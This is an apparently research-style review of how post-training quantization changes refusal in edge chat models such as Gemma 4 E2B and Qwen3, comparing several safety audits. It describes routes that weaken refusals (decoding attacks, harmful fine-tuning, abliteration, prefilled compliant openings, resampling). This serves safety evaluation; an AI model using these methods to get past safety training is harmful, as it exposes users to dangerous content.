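# Post-training quantization and refusal behaviour in edge language models: what changes, and what deployment checks should test

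## What happens to a chat model between safety training and a phone?

Post-training quantization (PTQ) shrinks a neural network after training. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number. PTQ rounds the weights to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer without retraining, so that a chat model too large for a phone or laptop fits into memory and runs at a tolerable speed. Quantized models are the norm on personal hardware. Most deployments of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, use quantized rather than full-precision files, according to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a comparison of the program's quantization formats.

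Chat models also learn, in the last stages of training, to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The weights that produce refusals are among those that PTQ rounds. Developers mostly test for safety before the rounding, on the 16-bit model (the *original*). The people who make a particular compressed file (a *build*) mostly check that it still predicts text and answers exam questions about as well as the original. Those checks do not test whether the build still refuses what the original refused, and published experiments disagree on whether it does.

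Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that Google released in April 2026, is convenient to follow from training to phone because anyone may download and convert it. It has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with its embedding tables, which according to Google DeepMind's model card are used only for quick lookups. It is also closely related to a mass-market product. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, called the Gemma 4 models the foundation of the next Gemini Nano, the model that Android phones run locally.

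### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and the pretrained model will continue a request for a phishing email about as readily as a request for a recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changes this by training the model on example requests *x*, each paired with the reply *y* that developers want. Training adjusts the weights to lower −log p(*y* | *x*), a penalty that grows as the model assigns that reply less probability. When *x* is a harmful request and *y* is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to respond to *x* and to similar requests with an opening like "I can't help with that".

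In preference training, developers collect two replies to each prompt, have people or another model mark the better one, and train the chat model to make that reply more likely relative to the worse one. Some do this with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, while others train on the pairs directly. The better reply is a refusal if the request is harmful, and a helpful answer if the request is harmless but sounds alarming, such as how to kill a stuck process on Linux. From these comparisons, the model learns roughly which requests to refuse.

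The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) discloses little about the model's safety training. It lists the content that the model should not produce, from child sexual abuse material to harassment, and says that the team filtered unsafe examples out of the fine-tuning data. It also mentions "train-time mitigations" without describing them.

Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful prompts rather than a list of forbidden topics. Given a harmful prompt, the model assigns "I can't" a higher probability than "Sure, here is", by a margin that varies from prompt to prompt. Google DeepMind recommends running Gemma 4 at a temperature of 1.0, at which the software picks each word at random from the more likely candidates, so the same build can refuse a prompt and comply with it a minute later.

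### Measuring refusal

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, or of jailbreak prompts, that it complies with. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request reworded to get around the safety training. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request. Researchers measure it on harmless prompts, often ones with alarming words. They measure it separately because a model that declined everything would have a refusal rate of 100% and an ASR of zero but would be useless.

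Refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%, since some replies are neither a refusal nor an answer. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) sorted replies into safe, unsafe and invalid. On the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, the full-precision Gemma-7B-Instruct gave 92.9% safe replies and 6.9% unsafe ones. After quantization with SmoothQuant, the safe and unsafe shares both fell to zero. Because 99.8% of the replies were now invalid, the model was no longer usable, but a check that measured only ASR would have recorded a safety improvement.

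Safety evaluation usually comes after fine-tuning and before conversion. The Gemma Team ran automated and human evaluations without safety filters, so that the results would reflect the model's own behaviour. They report "minimal policy violations" at every model size and few unjustified refusals, but give no rate for either. They also give no separate safety results for the quantized versions they release alongside the originals.

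### The arithmetic of rounding

Quantization in its commonest form replaces each weight *w* with a small integer *q*. The file also holds a step size *s* (the scale) and an integer offset *z* (the zero-point), from which the runtime recovers an approximate weight *ŵ*:

q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, lowest, highest)

ŵ = s × (q − z)

Clamping moves any integer outside the available range to the nearest end of that range. The source code of aprender-quant, a library that writes llama.cpp-compatible weights, has nearly the same steps: adding an offset, dividing by the scale, rounding and clamping.

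For example, the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.06 and 0.70 can be quantized to signed 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7. With a zero-point of 0 and a step of 0.1, the integer 7 represents the largest weight. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so the step shrinks to 0.70/127, or about 0.0055.

| Weight | 4-bit integer | Recovered weight | Error | 8-bit integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
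| 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 76 | 0.4189 | −0.0011 |
| −0.13 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.03 | −24 | −0.1323 | −0.0023 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.04 | 11 | 0.0606 | +0.0006 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 127 | 0.7000 | 0 |

Unless a weight is clamped, its error is at most half a step, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and less than 0.003 at 8 bits. The 4-bit errors can be large relative to the weights. For example, the weight of 0.06 has grown by two thirds.

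The zero-point helps when the weights are spread unevenly around zero, as these are. The signed 4-bit grid above leaves the integers from −8 to −2 unused. Mapping the interval from −0.13 to 0.70 onto the unsigned integers from 0 to 15 gives a step of about 0.055 and a zero-point of 2, which makes the grid almost twice as fine with the same four bits.

One large weight can make the grid too coarse for the other weights that share its scale. If the example also included a weight of 7.0, the signed 4-bit step would have to rise to 1.0, so 0.42, −0.13 and 0.06 would all become zero and 0.70 would become 1. Many quantizers therefore use a separate scale for each small group of weights, often 32. Others use one scale per channel (a whole row of the weight matrix), which suits some hardware better but lets one outlier affect more weights.

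Scales also take up space, but the number in a format's name doesn't include it. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool therefore lists 8.50 measured bits per weight for Q8_0. It lists 4.89 for the popular Q4_K_M and 2.00 for IQ1_S, whose name suggests one bit. Two studies of "4-bit" models may therefore have tested different amounts of rounding.

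### Choosing how to round

The procedure in the table is round-to-nearest, applied group by group, and it needs no data beyond the weights. Most of the better-known alternatives use calibration data, a small sample of text that the quantizer runs through the model to record the inputs each layer receives. A few hundred sequences are enough for the usual methods, according to *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026), which puts the main methods into one mathematical framework.

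GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After rounding each column, it adjusts the unrounded columns to offset the error introduced into the layer's output. For example, if rounding raises one weight by 0.04, and the input to that weight tends to rise and fall with the input to the next, lowering the next weight before rounding it will cancel part of the error. GPTQ needs calibration data to estimate which inputs move together.

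AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) reduces rounding error in the weights that are multiplied by large activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Errors in these weights matter more. AWQ uses calibration data to find the input channels with large activations, then scales up their weights before rounding so that the rounding error is proportionally smaller. Dividing the matching activations by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. Like GPTQ, AWQ is designed to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to the original's, and Xu points out that both methods treat every token of that text as equally important.

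SmoothQuant uses the same algebra to prepare a model for rounding activations as well as weights. Activations are difficult to round because a few channels carry values far larger than the rest, and a grid wide enough to cover them would round the other channels too coarsely. SmoothQuant divides each of those large channels by a factor computed from calibration data and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same factor, which shifts some of the range to the weights.

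In llama.cpp's k-quants, the family that includes Q4_K_M, groups of weights sit inside larger blocks. According to Modular's *block_Q4_K* documentation, a block holds 256 weights of 4 bits each, 12 bytes of 6-bit scales and minimums for the groups, and two 16-bit numbers that scale those values. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M averages more than this because it keeps some parts of the model at more bits (S, M and L stand for small, medium and large mixtures). The k-quants don't require calibration data, but llama.cpp's developers highly recommend supplying an "importance matrix", computed from sample text, that gives some weights priority in the rounding. Two files labelled Q4_K_M can therefore differ, depending on whether somebody supplied a matrix and what text it was computed from.

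Quantization-aware training (QAT) differs from all of these methods because it simulates the rounding while training continues, so the weights can adapt to the coarse grid, whereas PTQ takes finished weights as they are. This matters for Gemma because Google's own compressed versions come from QAT. In *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google claims higher quality than from standard PTQ, but acknowledges that PTQ already preserves quality well. The announcement discusses quality, memory and speed, but reports no safety results. Safety findings from PTQ studies cannot be assumed to apply to QAT models, since further training can alter behaviour in ways that rounding alone does not.

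### Why phones often round the activations too

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in few bits and calculates in higher precision. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that, at a high level, all of llama.cpp's quantization works this way, with the program expanding the weights when it needs them. For speed, some of llama.cpp's processor routines also round activations to 8 bits while running. Weight-only quantization saves time as well as space, because text generation is limited mainly by how fast a device can fetch weights from memory. Researchers write W8A8 for 8-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and W4A4 for 4 bits of each.

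An app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can use perhaps 2 GB before the operating system shuts it down, according to *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an essay by an engineer who works on mobile models. Memory is also getting scarcer, with less in the Pixel 11 Pro than in the Pixel 10 Pro. The engineer therefore tends to quantize activations as well as weights in models where activations take up much of the memory.

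The other reason is that the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones handle integer multiplication efficiently, which requires both the weights and the activations to be integers. If the activations stay in floating point, the chip must first convert the weights back to floating point. For Gemma's mobile format, Google also fixed the activation scales during training, so the phone doesn't have to compute them for each input. However, with a fixed scale, any activation beyond the expected range gets clamped.

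Dynamic quantization avoids that problem by setting the activation scales at run time from the actual activation values. Qualcomm's *Export a TensorFlow model to LiteRT* describes a version that computes with 8-bit weights and activations and needs no calibration data.

### From the converted file to the device

Each runtime, the program that executes the model on the device, takes its own kind of file.

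| Runtime | File | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | GGUF | Laptops, desktops and some phones; Q4_0, k-quants and other weight formats |
| MLX | Safetensors weights in MLX's own layout | Apple-silicon computers; weights quantized in groups |
| LiteRT and LiteRT-LM | .tflite; .litertlm for language models | Android, iOS, web, desktop and small boards |
| ExecuTorch | .pte | Phone apps built from PyTorch models |
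| Core ML | .mlpackage, or the older .mlmodel | Apple devices, on processor, GPU or neural engine |

Practice varies by runtime. PyTorch's *HQQ-INT8-INT4 google/gemma-3-4b-it model*, a build of an earlier Gemma for ExecuTorch, combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit dynamic activations. Google's *LiteRT* announcement describes models that run on the NPU where possible and otherwise on the GPU or main processor, so the same file may run with different arithmetic on two phones.

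There is more than one way to get Gemma 4 E2B onto a device. Google's QAT version mixes 2-, 4- and 8-bit weights, according to LiteRT Community's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm* card, and needs as little as 0.8 GB for its text weights, compared with 4.6 GB at 16 bits. The file on disk is 2.58 GB because it also contains 1.12 GB of embeddings and the image and audio components.

A developer who has fine-tuned the model for an app will more likely end up with PTQ. Google's *Gemma 4* guide for LiteRT-LM gives the command for converting custom weights. By default, the exporter rounds weights to 8 bits with one scale per channel and leaves activations in 32-bit floating point, as Google's *Convert PyTorch GenAI models for on-device inference* explains. soniqo's *Gemma 4 E2B LiteRT LM*, a third-party build from the same exporter, instead has 4-bit weights and takes up 2.39 GB. It has the same model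 name as Google's file and is almost the same size, but its weights were only rounded, while Google's went through further training.

The conversion can also change the text around the user's prompt. A chat model's training, including its training to refuse, uses a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Google warns that the template supplied with Gemma 4 may not work in LiteRT-LM, and its example command substitutes another. If a model converted this way refuses less often than the original, the cause could be the rounding, the new template or both. To separate the two, a tester would have to run the original model with the new template as well.

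## Does 4-bit or 8-bit quantization make models refuse less?

Quantizing to 4 bits sometimes makes a model refuse less, but many 4-bit builds refuse about as often as their originals, and a few refuse more. At 8 bits, most tests show little change. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared nine models before and after quantization. In seven of them, the attack success rate (ASR) at 4 bits was no higher than the original's. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), however, concluded that every quantization method it tested made models less safe.

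Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether quantization makes models refuse less. Chen and colleagues cite an early study of GPTQ and AWQ by Hong and colleagues (2024) for the damage that post-training quantization can do to safety. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that compression can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports that Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) applied the same two quantizers to Vicuna 13B and saw more resistance to complex jailbreaks. Some of the conflict comes from differences between models and quantizers, and some from comparisons that measure other effects besides rounding.

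### Two tests of the same Qwen models

Prosvirnin and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, chat models small enough for a phone. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested the same two models but got different results at 4 bits.

Prosvirnin and colleagues rounded the weights to NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels. They gave the original and 4-bit versions of each model 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreak research, and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A small grader model scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for harmful. Harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8% in Qwen3-1.7B and stayed at 4.8% in Qwen3-4B. The rate also fell or stayed the same in the other four models, including Gemma 2 9B. These results are better read as no change than as an improvement, since the largest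 drop, 2.9 points, is only nine prompts. Over-refusal changed by a point or less.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 300 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. They put five worked examples before each request and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge whether the model had complied. The original model complied with 14.7% of requests and the 8-bit build with 13.3%. Compliance changed in opposite directions in the two 4-bit builds. It fell to 11.0% in the build made with AWQ and rose to 19.0% in the build made with a plain quantizer, which rounds groups of 128 weights to evenly spaced levels.

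Those differences are small enough to be chance, as 19.0% is only 13 prompts more than 14.7%. But the plain build also did worse in a separate run on 426 requests, scored by a judge model fine-tuned for SORRY-Bench. The build complied with 44.1% of them, against 35.9% for the original, and that gap of 35 prompts is less likely to be chance. The original's own rate more than doubled between the two runs, a much bigger difference than quantization made in either. ASR levels from different papers are therefore not comparable, and only comparing a build with its original under the same set-up gives much evidence about the effect of rounding.

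Qwen3-1.7B seems to have lost much more. The original complied with 56.7% of 450 requests, the 8-bit and AWQ builds with about 60%, and the plain 4-bit build with 77.6%. But the plain 4-bit build was also badly broken. Its score on a coding test dropped from 41.5% to 9.2%, and Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of its SORRY-Bench replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's. Since 77.6% and 42% add up to 119.6%, at least 19.6% of its replies must have been classed as both compliant and incoherent, which is almost as large as the 20.9-point rise in compliance. Some of those replies may still have contained harmful material, but the rise is poor evidence that the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. A broken model can look more dangerous, as here, or safer, as Gemma-7B did after SmoothQuant, depending on how the judge treats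 incoherent replies.

The two groups used different quantizers, prompts and judges, so it is unclear from their results which of these explains their disagreement over Qwen3-1.7B. The two 4-bit builds of Qwen3-4B suggest that the quantizer alone can matter. The model matters too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found shifts in opposite directions in two other small models, using the same quantizer but a different test for each shift.

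### The safest quantizer depends on the model

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantization methods more systematically, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. AWQ and QUIK both round weights to evenly spaced levels, but QUIK leaves some of the most important weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which replaces each small group of weights with the closest entry in a shared codebook.

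To find prompts that would show differences between the builds, the researchers started with XSafety, an existing set of safety questions. GPT-4o estimated ten times how likely a model was to decline each question, and the researchers dropped questions whose average estimate was below 50 out of 100. After a manual review, they had 1,067 English prompts, which they call OpenSafetyMini. Gemma 2 27B then judged whether each reply was safe. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, so these percentages are not quite refusal rates.

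| Build | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies | Shift | Mistral-7B: safe replies | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | | 84.8% | |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | +0.2 | 76.4% | −8.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | −3.6 | 83.1% | −1.7 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | −8.6 | 79.5% | −5.3 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | −4.0 | 77.9% | −6.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | −8.8 | 70.1% | −14.7 |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. With about a thousand prompts, a shift of a point or two could be chance, but 8.4 points is well beyond that. The number of bits doesn't determine the order either, because the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QuIP# build. Kaya reports that Kharinaev and colleagues later extended the audit to 66 quantized variants and still found no method consistently safest.

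Some of this did not show up on the easier XSafety questions, where the AWQ and QUIK builds of Llama were within 0.6 points of the original and of each other. On OpenSafetyMini, the two builds were almost four points apart. A test made up of requests that nearly every build handles safely will miss a modest loss of safety.

Five linguists also labelled replies from four Llama builds by hand as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or error (gibberish or repetition). They found 7.4% of the original's replies unsafe and 7.8% of the 4-bit QUIK build's, which agrees with the judge's finding that QUIK did not visibly harm Llama. For the 2-bit QuIP# build, unsafe replies rose to 13.5% and errors rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The fourth build, an "abliterated" 16-bit Llama whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, gave 37.0% unsafe replies, so quantization raised the unsafe rate much less than this deliberate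 edit did.

The judge agreed with the linguists 92% of the time, but its errors were uneven. 2-bit QuIP# lowered Llama's share of safe replies by 11.8 points according to the linguists' labels, but by 8.8 points according to the judge's. No human labelled replies from any of the Mistral or AWQ builds, so the reversal between QUIK and AWQ is based only on the judge's labels.

A multiple-choice test would not have detected even the removal of refusal. SafetyBench asks models to pick the safe answer to questions on topics such as ethics, health and crime. The original Llama and the abliterated copy both scored 73.9%. The abliterated model could still identify safe answers, but it no longer refused to give unsafe ones.

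The choice of quantizer made an even larger difference in Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). According to Kaya's summary, some AWQ, GPTQ and 2- to 3-bit GGUF builds changed refusal by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M build changed it by more than 3.

### The wrong baseline for Llama-2

The most alarming numbers for ordinary 4-bit rounding are in *Q-resafe*, a paper mainly about repairing quantized models. Before applying the repair, Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct under several quantizers. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3% for the original Llama and 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build. A reader could easily conclude from this increase that rounding the weights nearly eliminated refusal.

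The two figures come from different tests. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a "decoding attack", which keeps the prompt the same but changes how the software samples the reply. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Llama-2 is vulnerable to such changes even at full precision, so each AWQ figure should be compared with the full-precision model's result under the same sampling setting.

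| Sampling setting | Original ASR | AWQ 8-bit | AWQ 4-bit | Shift at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | +7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% | +4.5 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% | +12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% | +16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | +13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% | +17.3 |

In their discussion, Chen and colleagues compare the AWQ build with a baseline from the wrong setting. They describe a rise from 29.8% to 42.4% at temperature 0.95, but their detailed results list the 42.4% at top-p 0.7, where the original model scored 25.1%. The AWQ build therefore raised the rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points, depending on the setting, not by 42. For Gemma, the rise was 5.7 to 7.5 points.

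Even the corrected shifts are large. Surprisingly, the 8-bit builds of Llama show at least three quarters of the 4-bit shift in every row, and for Gemma the two shifts are almost the same. Rounding errors are more than ten times smaller at 8 bits, so if rounding were the whole cause, the 8-bit builds should have stayed much closer to the original. Prosvirnin and colleagues saw 8-bit changes of no more than three points in either direction, and Kaya found no significant shift at 8 bits in any model. Some other difference between the original and AWQ runs, such as the software that ran them, may have contributed, but the results contain no evidence for a specific one.

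Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ at several bit widths, apparently with the model's default sampling. Llama's ASR was 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. If the sampling was the default, the right baseline for these figures is 0.3%, and 4-bit AWQ raised Llama's ASR by about 17 points. This is the better evidence in the paper that rounding weakened refusal, because ASR rose with each reduction in bit width.

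### Fine-tuning in the guise of quantization

The other three methods in *Q-resafe* train on example conversations. AQLM, as used there, adds fine-tuning to post-training quantization (PTQ). LLM-QAT applies quantization-aware training to all the weights. QLoRA keeps the quantized weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The last two are not PTQ methods.

Chen and colleagues ran each quantization method on three small sets of examples. The first contained ten ordinary exchanges from UltraChat, a dataset of harmless conversations. The second paired innocuous instructions with replies meant to make the model obedient, and the third paired harmful instructions with harmful replies. The 4-bit Llama models quantized using the ordinary exchanges had attack success rates of 18.5% with AQLM, 16.9% with LLM-QAT and 42.3% with QLoRA. The rates were between 71% and 85% when the other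 two sets were used.

A model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests will naturally answer more of them. Chen and colleagues compared their quantized models with the untouched original rather than with a 16-bit Llama fine-tuned on the same examples, so they did not isolate the effect of rounding, but their figures allow a rough separation. With the same method and examples, going from 8 bits to 4 raised Llama's ASR by 0.6 to 6.8 points. With the same method at 4 bits, replacing the ordinary exchanges with either of the other sets raised it by 41 to 66 points. The choice of examples therefore affected ASR far more than the bit width did, and Gemma showed the same pattern with smaller numbers.

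*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) comes closer to providing the missing control. The researchers put models through the full fine-tuning procedure, including quantization, on data the models had generated themselves, so there was little new to learn. Safety eventually fell slightly below that of the base models, but much less than after fine-tuning on new data. They concluded that the content of the training data caused the damage, rather than the procedure.

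Fine-tuning and quantization may still interact. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose substantially more of their safety during fine-tuning than full-precision models do. A developer who fine-tunes a model for an app and then ships it at 4 bits should therefore compare the original model, the fine-tuned model at 16 bits and the final build. Without testing the 16-bit fine-tuned model, the developer can't tell whether to fix the fine-tuning or the quantization.

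### Sampling makes refusals unstable

Prasad and Pal tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit with GPTQ and 4-bit with AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies, or about 2,000 for each of 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature. Because the 8-bit and 4-bit models were made with different quantizers, a difference between them could be due to the quantization method as well as the bit width.

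At 4 bits, ASR stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It also had the weakest safety before quantization. Prasad and Pal suggest as a rule of thumb that standard quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

The other audits offer mixed support for that rule. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B began with a much higher harmful rate than Qwen3-4B, but 4-bit rounding made neither worse. In *Q-resafe*, Llama-2 had a lower ASR than Gemma at default settings (0.3% against 9.2%), but its refusals usually weakened more under AWQ when the sampling settings changed. A low ASR at 16 bits is a good sign for the original model, but it does not replace testing the quantized build.

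Prasad and Pal found a bigger problem with temperature, which is that an average ASR doesn't show how often a model switches between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. Suppose model A always complies with the same 20 of 100 harmful prompts and always refuses the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of complying on each attempt at any of the prompts. Both have an expected ASR of 20%, but two attempts at the same prompt always give the same result with model A and differ 32% of the time with model B (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Someone who gives model B the same harmful prompt five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

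Prasad and Pal's measure of this decision instability (DFR) reached 53.0% in vulnerable models at temperature 1.0, even where average ASR had changed only modestly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which earlier tested four models on 876 prompts, also found that decisions could become less stable without average compliance rising. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which decisions flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. Average compliance across the four models was lowest at 1.0, possibly because the higher temperature produced less coherent replies.

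Prasad and Pal tested whether quantization and temperature magnify each other's harm. If they do, a build that passed at temperature 0 might then fail badly in normal use on a phone. They used a Compound Degradation Index, which is zero when the two changes together do exactly as much harm as the sum of their separate effects, and positive when they do more. The index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the combined harm was usually smaller than the sum.

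Llama-2's results in *Q-resafe* fit this, provided that the bit-width test used default sampling. 4-bit AWQ alone added 17.1 points to the original model's 0.3%, and a temperature of 0.95 alone added 29.5. Together they added 36.8 points, about ten less than the sum of the two. In the five other settings, the combined rise was also below the sum or within half a point of it. Quantization and sampling can each weaken refusal without making the other's effect worse, but the combined rate may still be too high to deploy the model.

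### The audits side by side

The table covers tests of harmful compliance. "Up" means that the quantized model complied more often, or gave fewer safe replies, than its original.

| Study | Models | Quantizer | Prompts | Decoding | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# at 4 bits; AQLM, QuIP# at 2 | XSafety, OpenSafetyMini | One reply per prompt | Up in most builds; flat for Llama with QUIK |
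| Chen and colleagues, AWQ | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | AWQ at 8 and 4 bits | Harmful instructions | Six altered sampling settings | Up in both models |
| Chen and colleagues, with fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | AQLM, LLM-QAT, QLoRA at 8 and 4 bits | AdvBench | Model defaults | Up, but mixed with the effect of training |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine models, including SmolLM3-3B | GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 | Harmful requests | Temperatures from 0 to 1.0 | At 4 bits, flat or down in seven; sharply up in SmolLM3-3B |
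| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Six models, 1.7B to 9B | 8-bit; NF4 at 4 bits | StrongREJECT | Greedy | No clear change |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 8-bit; AWQ and plain rounding at 4 bits | SORRY-Bench | Five examples before each request | 4B: down with AWQ, up with plain rounding; 1.7B: up, with many incoherent replies |
| Kaya | Three models, 3B to 4B | Several 4-bit formats; 8-bit | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | Greedy | At 4 bits, up in one model and down in another, on different tests |

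None of these studies describes a test on a phone. Agnihotri and colleagues ran their benchmarks on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. Kaya came closest to ordinary users' devices, with builds for MLX and llama.cpp. Because a phone's arithmetic can differ from a GPU's, a build that refused reliably in one of these tests would still need testing on the phone itself.

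## Would any disturbance of the same size change refusal?

A disturbance of the same size can change refusal, but not in a consistent direction. Kaya altered the weights of two small chat models by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in patterns unrelated to rounding. Some of these changes shifted one model's compliance with jailbreak prompts by six or seven points, but the direction varied and the average shift was close to zero. The models' actual rounding errors caused larger shifts, which grew as Kaya scaled the errors up.

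The answer could help explain why audits disagree. If any disturbance of a given size shifted a model's refusal behaviour in the same direction, that direction would be a property of the model, and testing one 4-bit build would give a fair indication of how another would behave. If the direction depends on the exact pattern of errors, two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently, and each needs its own test.

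Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already made this comparison for general performance in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*. They rounded the weights and activations of two BLOOM and two LLaMA models to 8 bits, then replaced the rounding error in each matrix with artificial noise of the same L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared errors). On a word-prediction test, the noise did about as much damage as rounding in BLOOM and much more in LLaMA. The damage therefore depended on more than the size of the error. The noise's random distribution hardly mattered, but noise that was largest on the smallest values almost destroyed the models, while noise that grew with the values did the least harm.

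In activation quantization, the error's size can matter more. According to *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), once a "rotation" has mixed the channels and removed most of the error's structure, most of the remaining damage follows the error's size. Neither result concerns refusal.

### How Kaya compared the builds

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, the language-model tool for Apple's MLX. Its default setting uses round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights, which gives 4.50 bits per weight. Every build answered the same prompts as its original model, with greedy decoding and at most 128 new tokens. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged whether the content of each reply did what the prompt asked, fully or in part.

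Kaya used two settings. In the first, Kaya fixed the first eight tokens of the reply as the start of a compliant answer, then measured how often the model went on to give harmful content in response to 562 harmful requests. This measures how firmly a model refuses, not how it behaves in ordinary use. In the second setting, the model chose its own opening in reply to 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection based on tactics that real users have tried. Kaya had first explored 200 other WildJailbreak prompts and kept these 400 for the final test.

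Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. The record is a set of dated entries in a private code repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to ask to see it.

An 8-bit build of each model showed how much labels change when the rate does not. Running the original twice on the same 100 prompts gave identical text every time in the two models checked. The 8-bit builds predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet with the opening fixed, only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the original's word for word. Some replies had crossed the line between refusing and complying:

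| Model | Churn at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits | Churn at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

Churn alone is poor evidence of harm. At 4 bits, the label changed on 104 of Llama-3.2-3B's 562 prompts, but the changes were evenly split between the two directions. Kaya therefore used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose labels changed and checks whether they changed in one direction more often than chance would explain.

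### Two shifts in opposite directions

With the opening fixed, the judge found harmful content in 18.0% of replies from the original Qwen2.5-3B and 24.2% from its 4-bit build. On 68 prompts only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful, and on 33 only the original's was. The 6.2-point increase has a 95% interval of 2.8 to 9.8 points.

Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand across the three models, without seeing which build had written each reply. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Cut-off replies probably account for much of the gap between Kaya's labels and the judge's. Of the 4-bit build's replies, 85% reached the 128-token limit, and many of these began like a refusal, shifted towards compliance and were cut off at about that point. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to count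 it only if it contained the harmful content itself.

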